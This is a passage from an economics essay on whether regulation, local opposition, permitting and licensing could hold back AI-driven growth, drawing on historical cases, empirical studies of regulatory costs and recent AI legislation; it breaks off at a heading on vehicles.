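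The best statistical evidence on machine-breaking comes from the "Captain Swing" riots, a wave of more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting and machine-breaking that began in the English countryside in 1830. Threshing grain by hand had provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, searched old newspapers and farm surveys to find which parishes had the machines. Riots broke out in 26% of parishes with threshing machines and 14% of those without.

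Farmers may have avoided buying threshing machines where they expected riots, which would hide part of the machines' effect on rioting. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil. Heavy clay suits wheat, the only crop that the early machines could thresh at a profit, so farmers in clay parishes had more reason to buy them, however likely their labourers were to riot. This comparison also linked the machines to riots. The link was weaker near manufacturing towns, where labourers could find other work, and stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land.

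Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The army put the riots down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. Even so, the riots may have slowed technological change locally. In a working-paper version of their study, Caprettini and Voth (2017) reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas where riots had occurred, though the abstract of the published article leaves this out. Farmers elsewhere could mechanize freely, so the national effect was probably small.

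### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the usual modern example of a productive technology that regulation stalled. It supplied about a sixth of the world's electricity in the mid-1990s and supplies less than a tenth today. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compares reactor construction costs, excluding interest and adjusted for inflation. American reactors begun around 1967 cost roughly $600 to $900 per kilowatt of capacity. Costs had already risen to $1,800 to $2,500 for reactors begun about five years later and finished before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Reactors still under construction at the time of the accident cost $1,800 to $11,000.

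Construction times also rose, from about six years to more than ten. The two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, entered service in 2023 and 2024 after about a decade of building. They cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate.

Regulation certainly contributed to the rising cost of building nuclear plants in America. In the 1970s regulators often changed their requirements while a plant was half built, so builders had to tear out finished work while the owner kept paying interest. How much of the total increase this explains is disputed. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates, Klemun, Kavlak and colleagues, 2020) attributes more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising labour. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between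 1976 and 2017, and safety rules accounted for only part of that. But regulation can also raise soft costs, as when an inspector demands more documentation and the builder hires more supervisors.

South Korea also regulated its reactors, and Lovering and colleagues found that the reactors' costs fell by about 1% a year between 1989 and 2008. A single utility there repeatedly built similar designs under fairly stable rules. The American problem may therefore have been less that the rules were strict than that they kept changing, in an industry that rarely built the same plant twice.

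The federal regulator, the courts, the state commissions that set electricity prices and well-organized local opponents could each independently hold up an American nuclear reactor for years. The potential economic gain was also fairly small, because Americans spend about 2% of national income on electricity, and coal and gas plants could supply it at a similar price. Even halving the price would have saved only about 1% of national income.

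Rival countries were free to go ahead, and France converted most of its electricity supply to nuclear power in about fifteen years. Other countries faced little pressure to follow, because cheap French electricity did not threaten their industries very much. Nuclear power stalled across most of the world even though no treaty prohibited it. Erdil and Besiroglu think nuclear energy is a poor guide to AI, since AI promises far more economic value and a possible military advantage. They are probably right about the incentives, but the case still suggests that one permissive country is not always enough to get others to follow.

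### How fast output has grown after reform

Institutions can also change quickly. In 1979 about 1% of China's collective farm teams had handed their land over to individual households, which could keep or sell whatever they grew beyond a quota. By the end of 1983 the figure was 98%. Lin estimated in *Rural Reforms and Agricultural Growth in China* (1992) that this change produced nearly half of the 42% rise in crop output between 1978 and 1984. That was a one-time gain of about 20%, or 3% a year while it lasted. Growth in farming slowed once nearly every household had its land.

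China kept growing because further reforms followed, among them special zones for foreign investors, private firms and freer prices. South Korea and Taiwan had already gone through land reform and then a turn towards exports around 1960. The official national accounts of these economies, and of the United States during the Second World War, give these rounded growth rates for total output:

| Economy | Period | Average growth a year | Fastest year |
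|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1978–2010 | 10% | 15% (1984) |
| South Korea | 1962–1991 | 10% | 15% (1973) |
| Taiwan | 1960–1990 | 9% | 14% (1976) |
| United States | 1940–1944 | 15% | 19% (1942) |

China's official growth figures may be too high. The economic historian Angus Maddison recalculated them in *Chinese Economic Performance in the Long Run* (2007) and got 7.9% a year for 1978–2003, compared with the official 9.6%.

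No large economy has sustained much more than 10% annual growth for decades, but rates of investment, workforce growth and productivity growth can explain this more simply than a limit on how fast societies can reorganize themselves. Suppose a country invests 35% of its output, owns capital worth two and a half years of output, and loses 5% of that capital to wear each year. Its capital then grows by 9% a year. If its workforce grows by 4% a year, counting better schooling, and its total factor productivity by 2.5%, output grows by about 8.5%, using the usual weights of 0.4 for capital and 0.6 for labour. This is close to the East Asian rates, and the calculation assumes no limit on how fast institutions can adapt.

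Estimates for the real economies are similar. In *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1995), Alwyn Young found that total factor productivity in South Korea and Taiwan grew by only about 2% a year. Most of the remaining growth came from putting more people to work, educating them for longer and investing a larger share of output, none of which can continue forever. If labour in the example grew by 30% a year instead of 4%, as an AI workforce might, output would grow by about 24%, although some investment would have to go into building the AI systems.

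So 10% annual growth looks more like the pace that human labour and capital allow in a country that is catching up than like a limit set by institutions. A Communist state and two capitalist dictatorships reached nearly the same rate with quite different laws and firms, which supports this reading. But none of them tested whether its courts, cities and ministries could cope with 30%. In Clancy and Besiroglu's debate, Besiroglu cited East Asia as a reason not to dismiss very fast growth. Clancy accepted the precedent but pointed out that a sudden influx of intelligence had not caused it. The East Asian economies were also copying existing technologies, and could see from richer countries which institutions went with them.

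### Emergencies

The United States was at the technological frontier in 1940, which makes its wartime growth more surprising. Much of that growth came from using idle resources. Unemployment fell from nearly 15% in 1940 to just over 1% in 1944, while more than 11 million people served in the armed forces. The government also suspended many ordinary market rules. It told carmakers to stop making civilian cars in early 1942, rationed steel and rubber, controlled prices, and bought more than two-fifths of the country's output. Because the government ordered huge numbers of identical aircraft and ships, firms had little reason to worry about finding buyers.

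Some economists doubt that output grew this fast. The historian Robert Higgs has argued that statisticians cannot value a bomber the way they value a car, because no consumer chose to buy it at its price. On that view, much of the boom is an artifact of accounting, and private living standards rose little, if at all, before 1945. Official output fell by more than a tenth in 1946, when military orders stopped. The figures are still good evidence that an advanced economy can redirect its factories within two years when almost nobody with the power to object wants to.

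Operation Warp Speed, the American programme announced in May 2020 to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines, is a smaller and more recent example. Vaccines commonly take about ten years to develop, and the fastest before 2020, for mumps, took four. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus in January 2020, and the Food and Drug Administration authorized the first vaccine on 11 December, three weeks after the manufacturers applied.

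Most of the time saved on COVID-19 vaccines came from overlapping steps that companies normally take one after another. A firm does not usually build a factory until it knows its vaccine works, because it would lose the money if the trial failed. The government took over much of that risk by paying for production in advance or promising to buy the doses. The FDA did not save time by asking for less testing before authorization. The two leading trials enrolled about 44,000 and 30,000 people, and the agency insisted on at least two months of safety data for half of the participants.

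Several other conditions helped speed up the COVID-19 vaccines. A 2004 law already allowed the FDA to authorize products in an emergency before full approval, and a 2005 law protected manufacturers from most lawsuits. Scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses and developing the messenger-RNA method that both leading vaccines used. The epidemic also shortened the trials, because enough volunteers caught the disease within a few months to show whether a vaccine worked. A trial for a rare disease would have taken years even with a helpful regulator.

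If an eleven-month cycle were normal, review would hardly limit growth. In the earlier example of a sector that doubles its performance with each generation, a ten-year review capped growth at 7% a year, while an eleven-month cycle would allow performance to more than double every year. But the government concentrated its money and its officials' attention on a handful of vaccines during a pandemic that was costing trillions of dollars, and most other medicines still went through the usual process. An agency facing hundreds of urgent AI-designed drugs at once could not prioritize them all.

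### What such cases can show about AI

Historians know most about the restrictions that failed. The spinning jenny is well known because it spread. Machines that guilds suppressed in every town, or that inventors never built because they expected suppression, left little evidence. The historical record therefore probably makes restrictions look less effective than they were.

People study South Korea, Taiwan and China because they grew so fast after reforms, but many other reforms produced nothing similar. Russia freed its prices and sold off its state firms within a few years in the 1990s, and its output fell by about 40%. Quick reform made very high growth possible in a few countries, but we can't estimate the odds of such growth from the successes alone.

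These cases are too few to do more than suggest a pattern. Restrictions lasted longest where local people could enforce them, the technology offered only a modest gain, and outsiders posed little threat. They gave way when a rival could take over the market or when a government thought national power was at stake. AI that could do most human work would offer a larger gain than any of these technologies, so restrictions seem more likely to delay growth than to cap it. But a licensing rule for a single profession might be much more like a guild's rule, since lifting each one would bring only a modest gain and local practitioners would defend it.

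Nobody could copy labour in any of these cases. Dufaud could easily get British methods, but he had to wait for a generation of French children to grow up before local workers could match British ones, and China needed decades to educate its workforce. A trained AI system's skills could be copied to another country in an afternoon, provided that country had the chips and electricity to run the system, so foreign rivals would catch up much sooner than Belgium did. Factories and hospitals would still have to reorganise their work around the new labour and get regulators' approval to use it.

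## Statistical studies of what regulation costs

Most regulation consists of thousands of ordinary rules about hiring, building, selling and keeping records, rather than export bans or wartime orders. Economists' estimates of how much these rules slow growth range from 0.1 to 2 percentage points a year.

### French firms with 49 employees

A French firm that hires its fiftieth worker must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. Many firms stop growing just short of fifty workers. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen (2023) asked whether these firms also invent less, since a successful invention would make them grow.

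Researchers matched the tax records of 182,347 firms from 1994 to 2007 with patents. The share of firms that patent rises steadily with size, dips just below 50 employees, and rises more slowly after that. Other factors might explain the pattern, so they also looked at exporters whose foreign markets happened to expand, such as a company already selling cars to China when Chinese demand rose sharply. On average, a 10% larger market led to about 1.1% more patents. Firms with 45 to 49 employees increased their patenting far less than their size would predict.

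This is some of the cleanest evidence on regulation, because a firm with 47 workers is otherwise much like one with 42. But it only shows that the rule discourages invention in firms near the size threshold. To estimate the effect on the whole economy, Aghion and colleagues fitted a growth model in which the rule acts like a 2.6% tax on profits. In the model, the rule lowers innovation by 5.7%, enough to cut annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. They acknowledge that this extrapolates "well away from the threshold".

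The rule deterred only small improvements, and firms near the fifty-employee threshold still made radical inventions. It also shifted patenting towards labour-saving technology. That makes it an odd precedent for AI, because a firm that grew by running more AI systems might never reach fifty employees and would then avoid this cost.

### Counting every federal rule

Dawson and Seater (2013), in *Federal regulation and aggregate economic growth*, used the number of pages in the Code of Federal Regulations as a measure of all American federal regulation. The code grew from 19,335 pages in 1949 to 134,261 in 2005. They estimated how output and productivity moved with the page count, allowing for tax rates and delayed effects, and concluded that rules added since 1949 had reduced annual growth by about two percentage points. Compounded, this means that the American economy would have been about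 three times as large in 2005 without those rules. That is hard to believe, because the United States was already richer than any other large country, and no large country with lighter rules has come near three times its income.

The estimated loss of growth from regulation has also varied considerably. A 2008 draft by Dawson and Seater put it at one percentage point a year. When Dawson later extended the data to 2016, the loss of output growth came to 1.4 points, and the loss of productivity growth fell from about two points to one. Dawson (2020), in *Regulation and Productivity Growth*, found that regulation's drag increased during the productivity slowdown of the 1970s, whereas the original estimate had shown the opposite. The original productivity model used 23 parameters to fit 57 yearly observations, which Dawson concedes risks overfitting. The update uses only 15. A deeper problem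 is that the data cover only the United States, so anything else that changed steadily after 1949, such as the shift from factories to services, can be mistaken for an effect of regulation.

Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto (2020), in *The Cumulative Cost of Regulations*, compared industries instead. They counted restrictive words such as "shall" and "must" in the rules that applied to each of 22 industries between 1977 and 2012, and fitted a model in which rules distort investment. They estimated that regulation slowed economic growth by 0.8 percentage points a year, so the economy would have been nearly 25% larger by 2012 if regulation had stayed at its 1980 level. The comparison is valid only if the reasons an industry attracts new rules do not also affect its growth. Banking does not meet this condition, because a crash both brings banks new rules and affects their growth.

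By contrast, the economists Tara Sinclair and Kathryn Vesey measured regulation by the budgets of the regulatory agencies and found no effect on output or jobs (described in The Regulatory Review's *Do Federal Regulations Impede Economic Growth?*, 2013).

One difficulty is that researchers disagree about how to measure regulation. Between 1978 and 1998, the page count of American regulations rose by 47%, while the OECD's index of restrictions on competition in seven industries fell by 66%. Both measures may be accurate. For example, governments let new airlines into the market but also wrote more rules about safety and the treatment of passengers.

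*Regulatory Accumulation, Business Dynamism and Economic Growth in Canada* (Gu 2025), a Statistics Canada paper, follows individual firms, which makes it possible to control for lasting differences between them, such as management quality. Canadian federal requirements increased by 37% between 2006 and 2021. Gu estimates that this reduced growth by 1.7 percentage points over the whole period, or 0.1 a year, and left business investment 9% lower. The annual figure is far below the American estimate of 0.8 points, a difference Gu attributes mainly to the study's better data.

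The gap between the two estimates may be smaller than it looks. In Gu's regression, a 1% increase in the number of requirements in force goes with 0.044 percentage points less growth a year for a firm. Taken literally, this means the whole increase in requirements would have lowered annual growth by 1.7 points by 2021, and by about 0.8 points on average over the period, the same as the American figure. Gu's smaller number comes from treating the new rules as a one-time loss of output. Fifteen years of data can hardly show which interpretation is right, but the two lead to very different results when growth is fast.

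### Housing in productive cities

The best-known estimate is probably from Hsieh and Moretti's *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation* (2019). They argued that New York and the San Francisco Bay Area restrict building so tightly that many workers cannot afford to move to where they would produce most. They fitted a model of where people live and work to 220 metropolitan areas, and found that the restrictions had lowered American growth by 36% between 1964 and 2009. In one experiment with the model, relaxing land-use rules in three productive cities raised GDP by 3.7%.

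In a comment with the same title in the same journal, Greaney (2026) tried to reproduce the 3.7% gain but found that the experiment lowered output, and traced the discrepancy to errors in the code. The model's results also depended on the unit used to measure population, an arbitrary choice that should not affect them. With this dependence corrected, relaxing the rules raises output by only about a hundredth of the original figure, or a few hundredths of one percent of GDP.

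According to Market Urbanism's *An Autopsy of Hsieh & Moretti (2019)?* (2023), Hsieh responded to an earlier version of this critique by saying that Greaney had ignored economy-wide adjustments that make the unit of population irrelevant, which left the alleged coding errors unanswered. The corrected figure also looks suspiciously low. A reader of Bet On It's *Hsieh Replies to Greaney* pointed out that if 5% of Americans moved to places where they earned 5% more, output would rise by 0.25%, about ten times Greaney's result. Housing rules may well reduce output by more than Greaney's result, but the claim that they cut American growth by a third no longer has good support.

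Studies of actual reforms find smaller effects. *Land-use reforms and housing costs* (Stacy et al., 2023) found that American cities that loosened their rules had about 0.8% more housing within three to nine years. Auckland, New Zealand, loosened its rules across most of the city in 2016. *The impact of upzoning on housing construction in Auckland* (Greenaway-McGrevy and Phillips, 2023) estimates that over five years the reform added permits for new homes equal to about 4% of the existing stock.

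### Competition rules and data protection

An OECD index has tracked restrictions on competition in energy, transport and communications since the 1970s. In *Regulation and Growth*, Andrews and colleagues (2025) used its latest version to study how opening these sectors to competition affects the industries that buy from them. They estimate that deregulation between 1980 and 2023 raised labour productivity across the economy by about 5% in total. During the fastest reforms, from 1995 to 2005, it added about a quarter of a percentage point a year. A follow-up by Andrews and Égert, *Regulation and growth reloaded*, found total gains of 1% from reforms in retail and 1.5% from reforms in professional services.

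Governments that open up their telephone markets often make many other changes at the same time, and the index cannot fully separate the effects. Aghion and colleagues criticise national indices of labour law for the same reason.

Few AI laws are old enough for statistical studies of their costs. The closest precedent is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in 2018. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer et al., 2024) used records from a large cloud-computing company and found that European firms cut the data they stored by 26% and their data processing by 15% relative to similar American firms, as if the law had made data 20% more expensive. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) found that European start-ups received fewer venture-capital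 deals relative to American ones, and that the drop was largest for young firms.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen and colleagues, 2022) found that after GDPR took effect, about a third of the apps in Google's store left the market and the arrival of new ones fell by half. The study relied mostly on comparing the periods before and after the law, so other changes to the store in 2018 could account for some of this. None of these studies measures national output, but they show that a general law can change, within a couple of years, how much firms use an input that AI depends on.

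### Why the estimates are so far apart

The French study is reliable but narrow, because it compares similar French firms and so can't detect any harm that regulation does to all of them equally. The American page-count study tries to estimate the total cost, but it has no comparison group, so its estimate depends on the assumption that it accounted for everything else that changed. Studies of single rules therefore tend to miss some costs, while economy-wide studies tend to attribute the effects of other changes to regulation.

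A reasonable guess seems to be that all ordinary regulation in a rich country lowers annual growth by a few tenths of a percentage point, though nobody has measured this cleanly. Much of the better evidence contradicts an estimate as high as two points, but not one of half a point.

### Rules that raise output

Gu warns that the Canadian figures leave out what the rules achieve. Some rules raise output, or protect people without visibly reducing it. California's safety agency randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection, which created something close to a randomized trial. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) found that the inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs, with no detectable effect on jobs, sales or the firms' survival.

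Rules can also create trust. In 1964 Congress required large companies whose shares traded outside the stock exchanges to publish the same financial information as listed ones. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen found in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (2006) that shares in the most affected companies gained 11.5% to 22.1% relative to comparable listed companies while the law was pending. Investors evidently thought the disclosure was worth more than it cost. Ash, Morelli and Vannoni found in *More Laws, More Growth?* (2025) that American states grew faster when they passed more detailed legislation, especially where firms had to make investments useful to only one partner and so needed to know in advance what would happen if a deal went wrong.

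The purpose of a rule seems to affect its cost. Ennis and Thanacoody (2025), in *Do product market reforms work?*, collected published studies of reforms between 1932 and 2011. Removing restrictions on competition cut prices by 19% on average, but restrictions meant to protect health, safety or the environment had smaller effects on prices. Studies of successful reforms may be more likely to be published, so the 19% could be too high.

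So far, the argument that rules help with AI rests mostly on theory. *Artificial intelligence*, a literature review for New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation (Le Quesne, Counsell and Sin, 2026), describes a model by Acemoglu and Lensman in which firms adopt AI too quickly because other people bear part of the harm from accidents. In this model, gradual adoption is better for society than unrestricted adoption or a ban. This is a claim about welfare, and slower adoption could still lower measured growth for a time. A serious accident could also lead to much harsher rules, in which case some early caution would prevent at least as much lost output as it caused.

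### From 3% growth to 30%

The economies in all these studies grew by a few percent a year. In an economy growing explosively, a rule might reduce growth by the same number of percentage points as in these studies, or by the same proportion. The table applies both assumptions to an economy that would otherwise grow by 30% a year. For the two American estimates, it adds the loss to actual growth, which averaged about 2.8% a year from 1980 to 2012 and 3.6% from 1949 to 2005.

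| Estimate | Growth without the rules | Loss, in points | 30% becomes, if the loss in points is constant | 30% becomes, if the share lost is constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aghion and colleagues: one French rule | 1.7% | 0.1 | 29.9% | 28.3% |
| Coffey and colleagues: US rules since 1980 | 3.6% | 0.8 | 29.2% | 23% |
| Dawson and Seater (2013): US rules since 1949 | 5.6% | 2 | 28% | 19% |

A constant share is the better guess for rules that work like a tax, because a tax takes more when there is more to tax. *Product market regulation and services productivity in the European Union* (2026), an OECD working paper, supports this with evidence that when an American parent company becomes more productive, its European subsidiaries usually do too, but gain less in countries and sectors with strict rules. A rule that blocks part of every improvement takes away more when the improvements are larger.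 However, the study covers ordinary improvements and cannot show whether the share would stay constant for something as large as AI.

On this assumption, the French rule becomes much more expensive. In an economy the size of France's, about $3 trillion, it would cost roughly $3 billion in its first year at today's growth rate and $50 billion at 30% growth. But even the implausibly large estimate in the last row implies only a slowdown, since output would still rise about 34-fold in twenty years.

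The result changes again if rules lower the level of output but not its growth rate. Ordinary regulation would then cause only a short delay. The 5% that OECD countries gained from four decades of deregulation equals about two months of growth at 30% a year. Coffey and colleagues estimate that US output would have been nearly 25% higher without the rules added since 1980, which equals about ten months of such growth.

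Statistical studies of past regulation probably understate costs most for rules that require a person to do a task, and these are the rules that would matter most for AI. Suppose the law says that a pharmacist must check every prescription. While no machine can do the checking, the law costs almost nothing, because pharmacies would employ someone to do it anyway, and a regression on past data will find almost no effect. Once AI can check prescriptions reliably, the same law limits how many a pharmacy can fill. In the growth models, reserving tasks for people did the most to hold output down.

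Higher costs would also give voters, firms and finance ministries more reason to repeal a rule, though how quickly they would act is uncertain. The people a rule protects would also have more to defend, because pay for the work it reserves for them rises as other goods and services become abundant. Canada took 30 years, from 1975 to 2005, to cut its score on the OECD's index of restrictions in energy, transport and communications by two-thirds. Output growing at 30% a year would increase more than 2,000-fold in that time.

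## Laws and permits that now limit AI

Few of the rules that could hold back AI were written with AI in mind. The new AI statutes mostly cover the few companies that train the largest models. The computing capacity those companies can build and the jobs AI may do depend mainly on older bodies, such as zoning boards, grid operators, drug regulators and professional licensing boards.

### Developing AI

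California's law on large AI models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model, and it is strictest for those with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires these larger companies to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of property damage. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model and report serious safety incidents within 15 days.

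None of these duties limits how capable a model may be. The closest to a limit is the duty of a company to follow its own framework. If a company had promised in its framework not to release models above some level of danger, releasing one would break the law. But the company could change the promise first, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Legislators first passed a version that would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but they later amended it to resemble California's law. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as built on the same template. SB 315 also requires annual independent audits from 2028. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's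 *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, would have barred large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. This requirement resembled a permit but did not depend on a test of the model.

These laws probably cost developers little. The California legislature noted that major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue. In the growth model with a constant burden on investment, a cost of that size would hardly change when growth passes 30%.

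Federal policy has changed direction more than once. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful models, and the federal government later opposed even the states' attempts to regulate them. In June 2026 President Trump partly reversed this opposition by signing *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under this order, developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to models with advanced hacking abilities before other trusted partners get them. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing, but Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that it sets up much of the system for reviewing models before release, including classified tests run by the National Security Agency.

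If a company released a new model every six months and could not start on the next one until the 30 days were up, the wait would slow it by about a seventh. The actual slowdown is probably much smaller, because developers can work on the next model while officials test the last.

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have since made further voluntary pledges to the White House. They agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls a month later, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

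Three proposals before Congress in December 2026 would go much further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act is the loosest and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

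The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials require developers to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Officials could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

This is the only one of these measures aimed at the feedback from AI research that makes growth explode in the models. Requiring human oversight would leave the kind of research bottleneck that Clancy described. A direct limit on capabilities would be stronger, but it would not affect the gains from existing models, which could take years to spread.

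The SAFE AI Act may never pass. It is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of it would take effect only after 18 months. An emergency power to halt models would take effect sooner. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes this power as reserved for a "serious and immediate danger". Members of the House had already proposed a similar power in July, after an OpenAI model carried out a hack (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Such a power would have no economic cost until officials used it, but the cost that year might be large.

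The European Union's AI Act is the broadest law of this kind. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of it with the California and New York laws because all three make developers assess and disclose risks. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue and order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

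The Act's heavier rules apply to uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring, lending, education and medical devices. Suppliers of AI for these uses will have to document their systems, show that they meet EU requirements and design them so that a person can oversee them. The rules were due in August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover. The Act does not generally require a person to make each decision, so how much human work it preserves will depend on what regulators accept as oversight.

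### Building data centres and power lines

AI developers need land, building permits and a great deal of electricity. At the start of 2026 the Texas grid operator had requests for more than 200 gigawatts from large new customers, mostly data centres. That is over twice the highest demand the state has ever recorded. Many of these projects will never be built, and some developers apply in several places to see which will connect them first. The requests therefore overstate demand, and they delay the serious projects because engineers have to study every request.

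New power plants also have to queue for a grid connection. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American plants completed in recent years had typically waited more than four years after requesting a connection, up from less than two in the early 2000s. Only about 13% of the capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2019 was running by the end of 2024. Power lines can take even longer. SunZia, a line from New Mexico to Arizona, took about 17 years to get from proposal to construction.

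Local opposition is also growing. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks it, found that opponents blocked $18 billion of American data-centre projects and delayed about $46 billion more between May 2024 and March 2025. In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on large data centres, but the governor vetoed it. By July New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, was facing criticism for a one-year ban on AI construction.

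Moratoria like these usually end. The Irish grid operator almost stopped connecting new data centres around Dublin from about 2022. In late 2025 the regulator again allowed connections for projects that bring their own generators or batteries.

As with regulatory review, a long wait does little harm to growth if many projects can wait at once. A limit on how much data centre capacity the grid can connect each year is more serious. Suppose a region has 50 gigawatts of data centres and can connect only 5 more each year. Capacity grows by 10% in the first year but by only 5% in the eleventh, and the rate keeps falling. This is the tightening burden that stops growth from accelerating in the models. It can arise without any new law if the grid authority's staff and budget stay the same size.

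Better chips would offset much of the delay in getting power. Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves by about 40% a year. While that lasts, a company that kept replacing its chips could expand its computing quickly without new power. Developers can also generate their own power instead of relying on the grid. Elon Musk's xAI ran gas turbines at its Memphis data centre for about a year before the county gave it an air permit in July 2025. Part of the delay comes from long order backlogs at turbine and transformer manufacturers rather than from law.

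### Using AI in the largest sectors

The economist Eli Dourado makes the best-known argument that rules will keep AI from raising growth. Dourado, in *Heretical thoughts on AI*, starts from the disappointing record of computers, the internet and smartphones, which changed daily life while American productivity grew unusually slowly. The essay, written in 2023, then asks what holds back each of four large sectors:

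- Housing is expensive in big cities mainly because of land-use policy, and local politics runs on trust and personal relationships, which computers do little to change.
- Energy companies know how to build solar farms, power lines and mines, but face years of permits, public opposition and lawsuits.
- Transport suffers from rules such as the ban on supersonic flight over the United States and resistance to smaller train crews.
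- Health care changes so slowly that it took a pandemic to bring even modest telemedicine.

Dourado expects AI to disrupt media, where nobody needs a permit, but estimates that media is perhaps 2% of world output. He concludes that without political reform in the bigger sectors, stagnation will continue however good AI becomes.

Housing, construction, energy, transport and health care produce roughly 30% of American output. Suppose that these sectors did not improve at all, that no more workers could enter them, and that AI made output in every other sector unlimited. The formula for closed professions, at ρ = −1, then allows total output to rise a little more than threefold, or about 8% a year if it took 15 years. That is much slower than explosive growth, but it is not stagnation. Dourado's conclusion therefore depends on the other 70% of the economy, including factories, banks, shops,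 offices and government, which the essay barely discusses.

#### Drugs

Dourado thinks AI's biggest contribution to medicine would be cheaper drugs, because a few pills can sometimes replace an operation by highly trained specialists. But the cost of clinical trials has risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, an increase that Dourado blames mostly on dysfunction in the industry. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group, published average times and success rates for drugs in trials between 2011 and 2020:

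| Stage | Average time | Share of drugs that advance |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I: safety, in a small group | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II: first evidence that the drug works | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III: large comparative trials | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91% |
| Whole path | 10.5 years | 8% |

The regulator's review takes only an eighth of the total time. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began offering reviews of one or two months for selected drugs, but the whole process would still take more than nine years. Most of that time is spent recruiting patients and waiting to see the drug's effects, although regulators decide how much evidence is enough.

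AI could produce many more drugs without any change in these rules. Only about one in 13 drugs that enter trials reaches the market, so if AI designed drugs that always worked, the same number of trials would yield about 13 times as many approved drugs. That would be a one-time increase, and each drug would still reach the market a decade after its first trial.

Progress beyond that would depend on how much designers need to learn from patients. Suppose they had to see phase II results, which take about six years, before designing the next generation, and each generation was twice as effective as the last. Medicines would then improve by about 12% a year. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that trials are the bottleneck but complain that the discussion usually stops there. They want researchers to ask what prevents faster methods of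 testing, such as simulating a drug's effects on a computer.

Drug approval matters more for health than for measured growth, since Americans spend only about 2% of national income on prescription drugs. Its effect on growth could be larger if new drugs let many more people work.

#### Licensed professions

Far more money goes to the people who provide care, and states decide who may provide it. In January 2026 Utah began a trial that lets an AI system renew routine prescriptions without a doctor's approval for each one. But Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025, and California requires a licensed clinician to make the decision when a health insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary. Most states also allow only licensed lawyers to represent clients. Kapoor and colleagues cite bans on AI legal advice as an example of protecting existing arrangements for their own sake.

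About a fifth of American workers hold an occupational licence. If all their work stayed with people and nobody else could enter their professions, unlimited AI in the rest of the economy would raise output fivefold at ρ = −1. Spread over 15 years, that is growth of about 11% a year. The real limit is looser, because a licence usually covers only part of a job. A lawyer can have AI search the documents and draft the contract, then check and sign the contract. How much work this saves depends on how carefully the lawyer has to check. Similarly, doctors would have very little work left if the rules let one of them supervise a thousand AI consultations a day, but would keep nearly all of it if they had to repeat each consultation themselves.

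#### Vehicles

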